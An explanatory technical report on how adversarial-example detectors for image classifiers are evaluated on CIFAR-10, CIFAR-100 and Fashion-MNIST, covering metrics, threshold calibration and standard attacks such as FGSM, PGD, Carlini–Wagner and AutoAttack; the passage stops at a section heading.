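# Evaluating adversarial-example detectors on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST: methods and limits

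## What an adversarial-example detector does and which images it is tested on

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. An image classifier is usually a neural network that gives each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial-example detector runs alongside the classifier, gives each picture a suspicion score, and flags the picture if the score passes a threshold, so that a person or another program can decide what to do with it. Researchers test most detectors on small public image sets, especially CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST.

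Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network return that label. The search succeeded on every network they studied, and people could hardly see the changes it found. Random noise has a much weaker effect. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the changes found by the search reduced accuracy to 0%, while random noise about 16 times as strong, enough to make the digits hardly readable, left it at 51%.

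Later definitions differ slightly. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) defines an adversarial example as an input x′ that lies within a distance ε of the clean image x and receives a different label from x. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) compares the classifier's answer with the true label instead. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) requires that a human annotator give both images the same label while the classifier does not. The choice of definition determines which images count as adversarial. If a classifier mistakes a clean image of a deer for a horse, the RobustBench definition already counts that image as adversarial, even though it contains no alteration for a detector to find.

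### A budget of 8 out of 255

A CIFAR image is a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the image consists of 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255. If an attacker may change each number by at most 8, a red value of 120 can become any of the 17 values from 112 to 128, and the whole image has up to 17 to the power 3,072 permitted variants, a number with 3,780 digits. Nearly all of these variants are harmless, and the attacker needs to find one that is not.

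For an ordinary classifier, an adversarial example nearly always exists. Croce and colleagues list a standard network that labels 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Its accuracy falls to 0.0% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, with the limit of 8 out of 255.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why such small changes can have such a large effect. The simplest classifier is linear: it multiplies every pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. If the attacker changes each value by ε, choosing up or down so that every change shifts the total the same way, the total shifts by ε × m × n, where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. With pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, ε is 8/255, or about 0.031, and n is 3,072, so the total shifts by about 96m. If the attacker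 chose up or down at random instead, most of the changes would cancel out, and the typical shift (for weights of equal size) would be about 1.7m. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same method to work on them.

The limit on the change is called the perturbation budget, written ε. It is meaningful only with a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of all 3,072 squared differences. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers under attack, sets the budgets for both CIFAR sets at 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2.

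The two budgets allow different changes to an image. An attacker who moves all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 produces a change with an L2 length of about 1.74, well over the L2 budget. Within an L2 budget of 0.5, the attacker can move every value by only about 2.3/255, or move a single value by half its range. A detection rate at one budget therefore doesn't predict the rate at the other. Croce and colleagues took both limits from earlier work, which had chosen them so that the image's true label should stay the same.

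### Scores, thresholds and families of detector

A detector uses a function s to turn an image x into a number, and flags x if s(x) is greater than a threshold τ. Most new ideas in detector design concern s. The choice of τ depends on how many false alarms are acceptable, because lowering it raises both the share of adversarial examples flagged (the true-positive rate, or detection rate) and the share of clean images flagged (the false-positive rate). *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets its threshold on clean images with a target false-positive rate of 2%. *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (2025) sets a stricter threshold on CIFAR-10, starting from the point where every clean image passes and then adding a margin. Detection rates from these two procedures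 are not directly comparable.

Detectors compute their scores in a few ways. One is to train a second network to tell clean images from attacked ones. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe a network of this general kind, ADNet. Such a detector needs attacked images to train on, and it may learn to recognize little beyond the attacks in its training data.

A second family of detectors uses the internal features that the classifier computes on the way to a label, and measures how far an image lies from where clean images usually lie. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) compares its method with two standard detectors of this kind. One uses local intrinsic dimensionality, which describes how an image's nearest neighbours spread out around it. The other uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the image's features are from those of a typical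 image of the class, allowing for how much that class normally varies.

Other detectors simplify the image, for instance by reducing the number of colours or smoothing it, and compare the classifier's predictions before and after. The classifier should still recognise a clean image of a ship, but simplifying an adversarial image may remove the finely tuned alteration and change the prediction. Aldahdooh and colleagues give feature squeezing as the example. Reconstruction detectors train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, on clean data only, and treat inputs it rebuilds badly as suspect. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) applies a variant of this to a classifier's internal features on CIFAR-100.

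The score that takes the least computation is the classifier's own confidence, on the theory that it will be lower for adversarial images. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) extends this by sliding a mask across the image and recording how the confidence changes as different parts are covered.

### Problems that resemble detection

Instead of relying on a detector, a classifier can learn to label attacked images correctly. The usual method is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data but tends to lower accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench list at 8/255 gets 75.28% of images right under attack and 93.6% when they are clean, compared with 99.5% clean accuracy for the best model without such training. On CIFAR-100, the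 average robust model trails the best ordinary one by 29.5 percentage points on clean images. Much of the appeal of detectors is that they can leave the classifier and its clean accuracy unchanged, although they raise false alarms. A detector also can't supply the right label and only warns that the classifier's label may be wrong.

Adversarial-example detection also differs from out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs unlike the training data. A photograph of a house number is out of distribution for a network trained only on animals and vehicles. An adversarial image of a cat still resembles the cat pictures in the training set, because its pixel values have been changed by only a few units each.

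In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested 16 detectors of unfamiliar inputs on adversarial examples and judged all 16 inadequate. On CIFAR-10, they used projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that raises the classifier's error in many small steps, with a budget of 8/255. Eleven of the 16 detectors had an AUC below 50%. The AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random clean image, so random guessing scores 50%, and a lower score means the detector tended to rate the attacked images as more normal than the clean ones.

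A likely reason is that PGD does not stop at the border between two classes. It keeps changing the image until the network is very confident in the wrong answer, and many of the 16 detectors treat high confidence as a sign that an image is familiar. The simplest detector, which uses only the classifier's highest class probability, reached 43.62%, which is evidence against the theory that classifiers are less confident on adversarial examples. The two best detectors, at 84.48% and 82.70%, both rely on the Mahalanobis distance, so the two fields are not sharply separated. PGD attacked only the classifier here and did not try to fool the detectors, which makes the other detectors' results look worse.

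A classifier with 94.78% accuracy on CIFAR-10 mislabels 522 of the 10,000 clean test images. A user would probably want a warning about these ordinary mistakes too, but an adversarial-example benchmark that treats every clean image as a negative counts each such warning as a false alarm. A detector can therefore score lower for behaviour that would be useful in practice, and a good score doesn't show how many ordinary mistakes the detector misses.

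### The three image sets

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 60,000 | 60,000 | 70,000 |
| Training / test | 50,000 / 10,000 | 50,000 / 10,000 | 60,000 / 10,000 |
| Size in pixels | 32 × 32, colour | 32 × 32, colour | 28 × 28, grey |
| Values per image | 3,072 | 3,072 | 784 |
| Classes | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Images per class | 6,000 | 600 | 7,000 |

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton made both CIFAR sets by labelling part of a much larger collection, the 80 million tiny images. They paid students to remove pictures that did not match their search term and to keep photo-realistic ones with a single prominent object. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The classes do not overlap, so neither "automobile" nor "truck" includes pickup trucks, as Krizhevsky explains in *The CIFAR-10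 dataset*. CIFAR-100 has finer classes, grouped into 20 superclasses of five. The trees superclass, for example, contains maple, oak, palm, pine and willow. CIFAR-100 is harder to classify than CIFAR-10 because it has only 500 training images per class and many of its classes are similar.

Fashion-MNIST is more uniform, with each image showing one garment, shoe or bag on an empty background. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017), in *Fashion-MNIST*, built it from the catalogue of their employer, the online fashion retailer Zalando. They took the front-view thumbnails of 70,000 products, trimmed the edges, shrank the longer side to 28 pixels by skipping rows and columns, sharpened the images, inverted the brightness and converted them to grey. They left out white products because these have little contrast with the light studio background. They intended the dataset as a direct replacement for MNIST,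 a set of handwritten digits that had become too easy, with the best networks exceeding 99.7% accuracy. A support vector machine, a much simpler classifier than a deep network, got 97.3% on MNIST and 89.7% on Fashion-MNIST.

Researchers use these images partly because attacking them takes relatively little computation, although nobody chose the images with attackers or robots in mind. Computation matters because an attack may have to run the classifier many times per image, and a full test needs thousands of images per attack. *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* made 10,000 adversarial examples per attack on CIFAR-10, one from each test image. For a set of more detailed photographs from the ImageNet family, it kept only 50 classes because the more complex attacks took so much time and memory.

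Researchers also use CIFAR-10 because they can compare their results with what others achieved on the same images with the same perturbation budget. RobustBench offers more than 80 models for download, and Bunzel counted 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on its L-infinity list alone. New detectors are still tested on CIFAR-10. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (October 2026) uses it as one of three test sets.

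Results are easier to compare for classifiers than for detectors, though. RobustBench ranks classifiers under one fixed evaluation, while researchers testing detectors mostly choose their own attacks, classifiers and thresholds. Aldahdooh and colleagues did run a common test of eight detectors on four image sets and published the framework for others to use, but CIFAR-10 was the only set from the table that they included.

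### What "95% detected on CIFAR-10" asserts

A high detection rate shows much less than it seems to unless the reader knows the rest of the test set-up, including which attack was used. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested one detector on one CIFAR-10 classifier and got an AUC of 0.982 against PGD but 0.880 against a simpler one-step attack. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack at the standard setting of 8/255 alters images so heavily that even simple detectors catch it almost perfectly, while other attacks succeed about as often and are much harder to detect. If so, a high detection rate at that setting is partly due to how heavily the attack alters the images.

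A detector's false-positive rate, the share of clean images it flags, matters as much as its detection rate, because a detector that flags every image detects 100% of adversarial examples. In the main comparison of *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), every method detects at least 99% of the adversarial examples, and the methods differ only in how many clean images they flag.

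The number of test images affects how precisely a detection rate can be measured. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* used 200 adversarial examples for each of nine attacks. With 200 examples, the measured rate of a detector whose true rate is 95% will typically fall between 92% and 98% by chance. With 10,000 examples, it will typically fall within half a point of 95%.

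A complete claim might be that a detector flagged 95% of the altered CIFAR-10 test images that fooled a particular classifier, at a threshold where it also flagged 2% of clean ones. In this example, the attacker ignored the detector, used one particular attack and changed each pixel value by at most 8/255. Such a claim is precise and useful for comparing two detectors in a laboratory, but someone choosing a detector for a robot needs to know how much of it still holds when the images come from a moving camera and the attacker has read the detector's code. Croce and colleagues, whose leaderboard did much to standardise the budgets, warn that a good result on it does not guarantee safety in real-world deployment.

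## How detection accuracy is measured

A detector can do one of two things with an attacked image: flag it (a true positive, TP) or let it through (a false negative, FN). It can also flag a clean image (a false positive, FP) or let it through (a true negative, TN). Researchers compute nearly all the usual figures from these four counts:

- true-positive rate: TPR = TP / (TP + FN)
- false-positive rate: FPR = FP / (FP + TN)
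- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged images that really are attacked
- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN), the share of all images that the detector sorts correctly

Many papers call the TPR "recall", and some combine it with precision in the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A few papers reverse the usual meaning of "positive". *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* labels normal images as positives, so a true positive is a clean image that passes. Readers need to check the convention before they compare rates across papers.

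### Two detectors with 60% accuracy

Suppose a test has 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images. Detector A flags 200 attacked images and no clean ones. Detector B flags 900 attacked images and 700 clean ones.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 20% | 90% |
| FPR | 0% | 70% |
| Precision | 100% | 56% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |

Detectors A and B both sort 1,200 of the 2,000 images correctly, an accuracy of 60%. Detector A misses most attacks, but all its warnings are right, so adding it to a classifier does little harm. Detector B would interrupt a user on seven out of ten clean images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) also uses 60% accuracy to show that a detector can be very useful or entirely useless, depending on its false positives.

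Accuracy also depends on the mix of clean and attacked images. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* tests on 2,800 clean and 1,200 attacked samples from CIFAR-100, so a detector that never flagged anything would be 70% accurate. The paper also reports an F1 score for the attacked samples, which would be 0 for such a detector, but F1 depends on the mix too. A detector that flags everything has an F1 of 46% on this test set and 67% on one with equal halves. TPR and FPR do not depend on the mix, because TPR is calculated only from attacked images and FPR only from clean ones.

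If a paper omits the false-positive rate (FPR), a reader can sometimes calculate it from the precision, the recall and the share of test images that were attacked. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) gives a precision of 0.97, a recall of 0.96 and an accuracy of 96.43% for CIFAR images with added Gaussian noise. That accuracy is consistent with a test set in which half the images were attacked, which would make the FPR 0.96 × (1/0.97 − 1), or about 3%. If only one image in ten were attacked, the same precision and recall would mean an FPR of about 0.3%.

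### Why a high AUC is not enough

Each threshold gives a detector one TPR and one FPR. The ROC curve plots these pairs for all thresholds, with the FPR on the horizontal axis, and the AUC is the area under it. That area equals the chance that a random attacked image outscores a random clean one, with ties counting half:

AUC = P(s(attacked) > s(clean)) + ½ P(s(attacked) = s(clean))

The AUC is convenient because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026), which tests a monitor for a surgical robot, uses it for that reason but warns that it is "not a deployment figure". A few clean inputs with very high scores barely change the AUC, but they determine the threshold needed for a low false-positive rate.

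A detector can have a high AUC and still catch no attacks at a low FPR, because the part of the ROC curve below 5% FPR is only 0.05 wide and contributes at most 0.05 to the area. If 5% of clean images score higher than every attacked image and the other 95% score lower, the AUC is 0.95, but the detector catches no attacks at any FPR below 5%. By the same argument, even an AUC of 0.99 doesn't guarantee that a detector catches any attacks at an FPR below 1%.

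A detector can have a better-than-chance AUC and still do worse than chance at a low false positive rate (FPR). *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) reports an example on CIFAR-10. Against one attack that took the detector into account, the detector had an AUC of 64.5%, but its true positive rate at 5% FPR was 2.7%, lower than the 5% expected from flagging images at random.

The TPR at 1% or 5% FPR is a better headline figure because a detector in use must let nearly all clean images through. The choice between 1% and 5% also matters. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) tested a CIFAR-10 detector against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack. The detector's TPR was 86.79% at 5% FPR and 57.67% at 1%.

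Measuring TPR at a low FPR takes more clean test images than measuring AUC does. *NeuroTrace* (2026) reports an AUC of 99.68% and a TPR of 89.0% at 1% FPR against one CIFAR-10 attack, but its test has only 200 clean images, so the 1% threshold depends on the two with the highest scores. For two attacks on malware classifiers, it reports an AUC of 100% but a TPR of 0.0% at 1% FPR. These figures can't both be right, since perfect separation means some threshold catches every attack without a false alarm. *NeuroTrace* attributes the zeros to the ROC curve degenerating when the separation is nearly perfect.

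### What researchers report

Carlini and Wagner recommended in 2017 that anyone proposing a detector report both its true-positive rate (TPR) and its false-positive rate (FPR). They asked for at least the TPR at 1% FPR and preferred a full ROC curve. They also made recommendations about the choice of attacks and datasets, and said that most of the papers they had examined followed none of their recommendations.

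Researchers in 2025 and 2026 follow the reporting advice unevenly. *NeuroTrace* gives the TPR at 1% FPR, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far give it at 1% and 5%. Yun and colleagues use the AUC for their main comparison and put rates at fixed FPRs in an appendix. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* reports both TPR and FPR, but on CIFAR-10 its detectors reach a TPR of at least 98.8% only at FPRs between 9% and 55%, so the results provide little information about performance at 1% FPR.

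Other papers emphasize figures that don't specify a false-positive rate. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* uses the AUC in its main table, and *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* uses it for its test on adversarial examples. *GraphRectify* (2026), also by Vashagh and Razavi-Far, uses the AUC as its primary metric and also reports accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5, which doesn't correspond to any particular false-positive rate. The abstract of *GradID*, by Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki (2025), reports detection rates above 92% on CIFAR-10 but not how many clean images the detector flagged.

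### Choosing the test images

A figure such as "95% TPR at 1% FPR" still depends on which clean images the researchers used to make the attacked ones. Wan and Yang (2026), in *VoteAlign*, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far use only images that the classifier labels correctly before the attack. Excluding mislabelled images raises the detection rate, but it is reasonable because the attack may leave those images unchanged, with nothing to detect.

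Excluding misclassified images from the clean half of the test is harder to defend. They are often the images a detector is most likely to flag, and a user can't remove them in advance. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 522 of 10,000 clean images, and the detector flags half of those and 2% of the rest. The false positive rate is 4.5% over all clean images, but a researcher who keeps only the correctly classified ones will report 2%.

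Evaluations differ in whether they count attacks that fail to fool the classifier. Wan and Yang exclude them, computing the detection rate only over images that the classifier labels correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. They use the same attacked images for every detector. In their analysis of classifier and detector together, Yun and colleagues count every attacked image in the TPR.

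Including failed attacks in the test set can raise or lower the reported detection rate. In the tests by Yun and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 classifier still labelled 25.75% of images correctly after the FGSM attack. At 5% FPR, the detector flagged 84.84% of all attacked images, while 9.20% got a wrong label and no flag. The detector therefore caught about 88% of the images that the classifier got wrong, so the failed attacks lowered the reported rate by about three points. Failed attacks would raise the rate if they left conspicuous noise in the image without changing the predicted label.

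Researchers also have to balance the classes that attacks target. An attacker who could pick any wrong label would probably make the classifier mistake many cats for dogs and few for trucks, and a detector that was good at catching images misclassified as dogs would get a high average. Vashagh and Razavi-Far prevent this by keeping 1,000 successful attacks per test, 100 for each of the ten target labels.

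A detector trained on attacked images usually scores best when it is tested on the same attack. One *NeuroTrace* experiment uses a single attack for both stages, with 800 clean and 800 attacked images for training and 200 of each for testing. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* also reports same-attack results, but adds results for a detector trained only on PGD and tested on other attacks.

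Overlap between training and test images can also inflate a score, because the detector may recognise images it was trained on. Wan and Yang checked image identities and file hashes to make sure no image was in both sets.

### Setting the threshold

To set the threshold, a researcher scores a further group of clean images, the calibration set. Yun and colleagues sort its n scores from lowest to highest and, for a target false-positive rate α, use the score at position

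k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 calibration images and a target of 5%, k is 96, so the threshold is the 96th-lowest score and at most four calibration images lie above it. A new clean image then has at most a 5% chance of scoring higher than the threshold, as long as it comes from the same source as the calibration images.

That 5% is an average over all possible calibration sets, and a single set can give a higher FPR. Yun and colleagues drew 100 calibration sets of each size and measured the actual FPR on 5,000 other images. With 100 calibration images, the FPR averaged 5.25% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and one set in twenty gave more than about 8.3%. With 2,500 images, the standard deviation fell to 0.25 percentage points.

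Wan and Yang use a stricter rule, Neyman–Pearson calibration, which limits the chance that the true FPR exceeds the target. Keeping that chance below 5% for a target FPR of 1% requires at least 299 clean images. With fewer, even setting the threshold at the highest calibration score doesn't guarantee the 5% limit.

Wan and Yang used ImageNet, which is much larger than CIFAR-10. They calibrated on 50,000 clean images and tested on another 100,000, where their detector raised 27 false alarms and its strongest competitor raised 89. At the same rates, the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set would produce about three and nine false alarms, and chance could easily obscure the difference. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* calibrates for a 2% false-positive rate on 100 clean images and tests on another 100. Two or three images therefore determine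 the threshold, and each false alarm in the test adds one percentage point to the measured rate.

Using the same clean images for calibration and testing makes a detector look better, because the FPR then matches the target by construction. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which tests detectors of malicious instructions hidden in text, sets its 1% threshold this way and states that the choice favours the detectors. Reading a TPR off the test set's ROC curve has the same effect. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far set thresholds on separate images for a target FPR of 5%, the FPR on CIFAR-10 test images averaged 5.55%.

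Choosing the threshold using attacked images gives a larger advantage, since a defender doesn't have samples of future attacks. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* compares thresholds on the same attacks it tests and highlights the results at 0.1. In one experiment, Razmjoo and colleagues set the threshold using held-out batches of both natural and attacked images.

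Even a carefully calibrated threshold can flag too many clean images if those images change. Yun and colleagues' detector flagged 78.78% of clean images after pixelation, at a threshold meant to flag 5%. Setting a new threshold on pixelated images reduced this to 4.88%. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of detectors for prompts that try to make a chatbot break its rules, tests for this problem. It sets one threshold on 200 curated prompts and another on prompts from real users, and reports the false-positive rate each produces.

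A detector that uses a single threshold for all classes might flag 5% of clean images on average, but 20% of clean cat images and almost no clean ship images. Vashagh and Razavi-Far therefore set a threshold for each class, at the 95th percentile of scores for the calibration images that the classifier assigns to that class. If a class has fewer than 20 such images, they use a global threshold for it.

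Per-class thresholds need more data than a single threshold. Vashagh and Razavi-Far reserve 15% of the training images for calibration, which is 7,500 images on CIFAR-10, or about 750 per class. The same share of CIFAR-100 would give about 75 per class, and the top 5% of those would be about four images. Tuning per-class thresholds on the test images would also do more harm than tuning a single threshold, because there are ten or a hundred to tune.

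Results vary from one training run to the next because networks start from random values and are trained on the images in random order. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained with three random seeds, and the detector's TPR at 5% FPR against detector-aware PGD on CIFAR-10 averaged 38.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points. Reporting only the best run could make the detector look several points better than it typically is.

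### How often the attacker succeeds

The detection rate among successful attacks doesn't tell how often an attacker gets what they want, which is a wrong label and no flag. Yun and colleagues call this joint success, and it is the product of two shares:

joint success = (share of attempts that fool the classifier) × (share of those that pass the detector)

The second share is the bypass rate. If one attack fools the classifier every time and the detector flags 90% of the resulting images, the attacker succeeds in 10% of attempts. If another attack fools the classifier 40% of the time and the detector flags a quarter of those images, the attacker succeeds in 30% of attempts. The second attack is more dangerous even though it fools the classifier less often. Subtracting the joint success rate from 100% gives the robust accuracy with detection, measured here against one attack rather than every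 allowed perturbation.

Joint success depends on the threshold, so it also needs a stated FPR. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) define the attack success rate at N% FPR, or SR@N, as the share of targeted attacks (those aimed at one particular wrong label) that succeed when the detector's FPR is N%.

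For example, suppose an attacker alters 1,000 images of other things to make the classifier label them "frog", and 900 get that label. At 5% FPR, the detector flags 300 of the 900, which is a detection rate of 33% among successful attacks. The other 600 pass, so SR@5 is 60% of the 1,000 attempts. If the defender lowers the threshold until the FPR is 50%, and the detector then flags 750 of the 900, 150 pass and SR@50 is 15%.

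Bryniarski and colleagues report SR@5 because many earlier papers used a 5% FPR. They include SR@50 as an extreme upper bound, since a detector that flags half of all clean images roughly halves the system's accuracy. Neither measure separates the classifier's contribution from the detector's. An SR@5 of 94% can mean that 94% of attacks fool the classifier and the detector flags none of them, or that all attacks fool the classifier and the detector flags 6%.

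A low SR@N on targeted attacks can also make a defence look stronger than it is, because untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong label, are easier. Bryniarski and colleagues, however, chose targeted attacks to show that defences fail, since a defence that fails against these harder attacks will also fail against untargeted ones.

### Images that are hard to count

Studies differ in how they count an image that the detector flags even though the attack failed to change its label. Wan and Yang leave the image out, while Yun and colleagues count it as a detection. *RedHerring Attack* (2025), which deals with text classifiers, counts the equivalent case as a false positive. The flag would help an operator who wants to know about tampering but needlessly interrupt one who only needs correct labels.

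*RedHerring Attack* alters texts so that the detector raises an alarm while the classifier still labels them correctly. In a test on 1,000 news texts, one detector wrongly flagged 685, of which the classifier had labelled 673 correctly. An attacker could use this to make people distrust a detector and switch it off. A test that counts only attacks that change the label would not reveal this weakness.

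An attacked image does no harm if the classifier still labels it correctly, even if the detector doesn't flag it. Such an image lowers the TPR if the researcher counts all attacked images, but it doesn't affect the detection rate among successful attacks. In the joint success rate, it counts as a failed attack.

Some false alarms on clean images are useful because they flag images that the classifier mislabels. Yun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results suggest that this was true of about a quarter of their detector's false alarms. Their classifier labels 92.49% of clean images correctly. With the detector running at 5% FPR, 88.70% of clean images get a correct label and no flag. About 3.8% of clean images are therefore labeled correctly but flagged, and the remaining 1.2 points of the 5% must be images that the classifier got wrong.

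## Which attacks are used, and how the score changes with them

The attacks in detector papers differ in how much they change an image and in how far they push it past the boundary between two classes. Both affect the detection rate, sometimes in opposite directions. On CIFAR-10, one well-known detector catches almost only large changes, while another works best on small ones.

### Attacks that follow the gradient

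Most attacks use a loss L(x, y), a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label y of image x. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, has one entry for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image. A positive entry means that raising that value slightly would increase the loss, and a negative entry means that lowering it slightly would. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes all the entries in one backward pass.

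The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step and uses only the signs:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

With a budget of 8 out of 255, FGSM changes a red value of 120 to 128 if its gradient entry is positive and to 112 if it is negative. If the loss were linear, no attack within the same L-infinity budget could raise it more than FGSM does. FGSM made one CIFAR-10 network mislabel 87.15% of the test images, with an average confidence of 96.6% in the wrong labels.

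The gradient at the clean image can be a poor guide a few units away from it. The basic iterative method (BIM) therefore takes several smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same but usually starts from a random point within the budget:

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which brings the image back within the budget whenever a step leaves it. For an L-infinity budget of 8, a red value that started at 120 and reached 129 goes back to 128. For an L2 budget, the projection shrinks the whole change until its length is within the budget. An attacker can also restart PGD from several random points and keep the best result.

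Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much PGD's results depend on its starting point. They ran the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but the losses were similar. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

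The number of attack steps matters most when the classifier is hard to fool. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attacks. It labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. A short PGD run already fools an ordinary classifier on nearly every image, so further steps mainly make the classifier more confident in the wrong label.

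### Attacks that search for a small change

PGD raises the loss as far as the budget allows. The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) instead looks for a small change that produces a chosen wrong label t, by minimising

‖δ‖ + c · max( max over i ≠ t of Z(i) − Z(t), −κ )

The first term is the size of the change δ. The second uses the classifier's raw class scores Z, called logits, and falls as the target class's score rises relative to the highest score among the other classes. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms.

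The confidence setting κ determines how far past the border the attack goes. Suppose the target is "frog". With κ = 0, the second term stops falling once the score for "frog" equals the highest other score, so going further doesn't lower the loss. With κ = 10, the term keeps falling until "frog" leads by 10. A lead of 10 in the logits makes "frog" about 22,000 times as probable as the runner-up. Two papers can therefore both report results "against CW" even if one tested images that were barely misclassified and the other tested images that were misclassified with near certainty.

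DeepFool also looks for a small change, but it accepts any wrong label. If a linear classifier separates two classes by the sign of f(x) = w·x + b, the shortest way across the border is

δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

which has length |f(x)| / ‖w‖. If f(x) is 3 and ‖w‖ is 10, the change has an L2 length of 0.3. For a deep network, DeepFool replaces the classifier with a linear approximation around the current image, takes this step, and repeats until the label changes. It needs no budget, because the size of the change is what it tries to minimise.

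### AutoAttack

PGD can fail for reasons unrelated to the classifier's strength. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced many failures to a fixed step size and to the usual loss, cross-entropy. When a network is almost certain of the correct label, the gradient of this loss is so small that a computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. In one CIFAR-10 network this happened for nearly every pixel value. Dividing all the logits by a constant restored the gradient and made PGD much more effective, without changing any predicted label.

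Croce and Hein therefore proposed a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits:

DLR = −(correct score − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

For a correctly classified image with top scores of 12, 9 and 6, the loss is −3/6, or −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 gives the same loss. They also changed how PGD chooses its step size. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and continues from the best image so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stalled.

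AutoAttack combines four attacks: Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD aimed at nine wrong classes in turn with a variant of the new loss, the gradient attack FAB, and Square, which uses no gradients. The gradient attacks take 100 steps per run, and Square can query the classifier up to 5,000 times per image. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers meant to be robust. For 13 of them, accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower than the original papers reported.

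AutoAttack removes the risk of a badly tuned attack on the classifier, but it is not designed to evade the detector.

### Attacks that only query the classifier

Some attackers can submit images to a classifier and see its outputs but cannot compute gradients. They can use attacks such as Square and HopSkipJump. Square needs the score for each class. It changes the colour of a randomly placed square within the perturbation budget, and keeps the change if it reduces the correct class's lead over the next-highest-scoring class. HopSkipJump needs only the predicted label. It starts from a heavily altered image that already gets a wrong label and moves it towards the clean image until the label is about to change back. It then queries nearby images to estimate the orientation of the boundary between the labels, adjusts its direction and repeats.

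HopSkipJump ends near the classifier's decision boundary with a small change to the image, while Square may use its whole perturbation budget. Detector papers often call both attacks "black-box", although the images they produce have little in common.

### The settings a paper has to state

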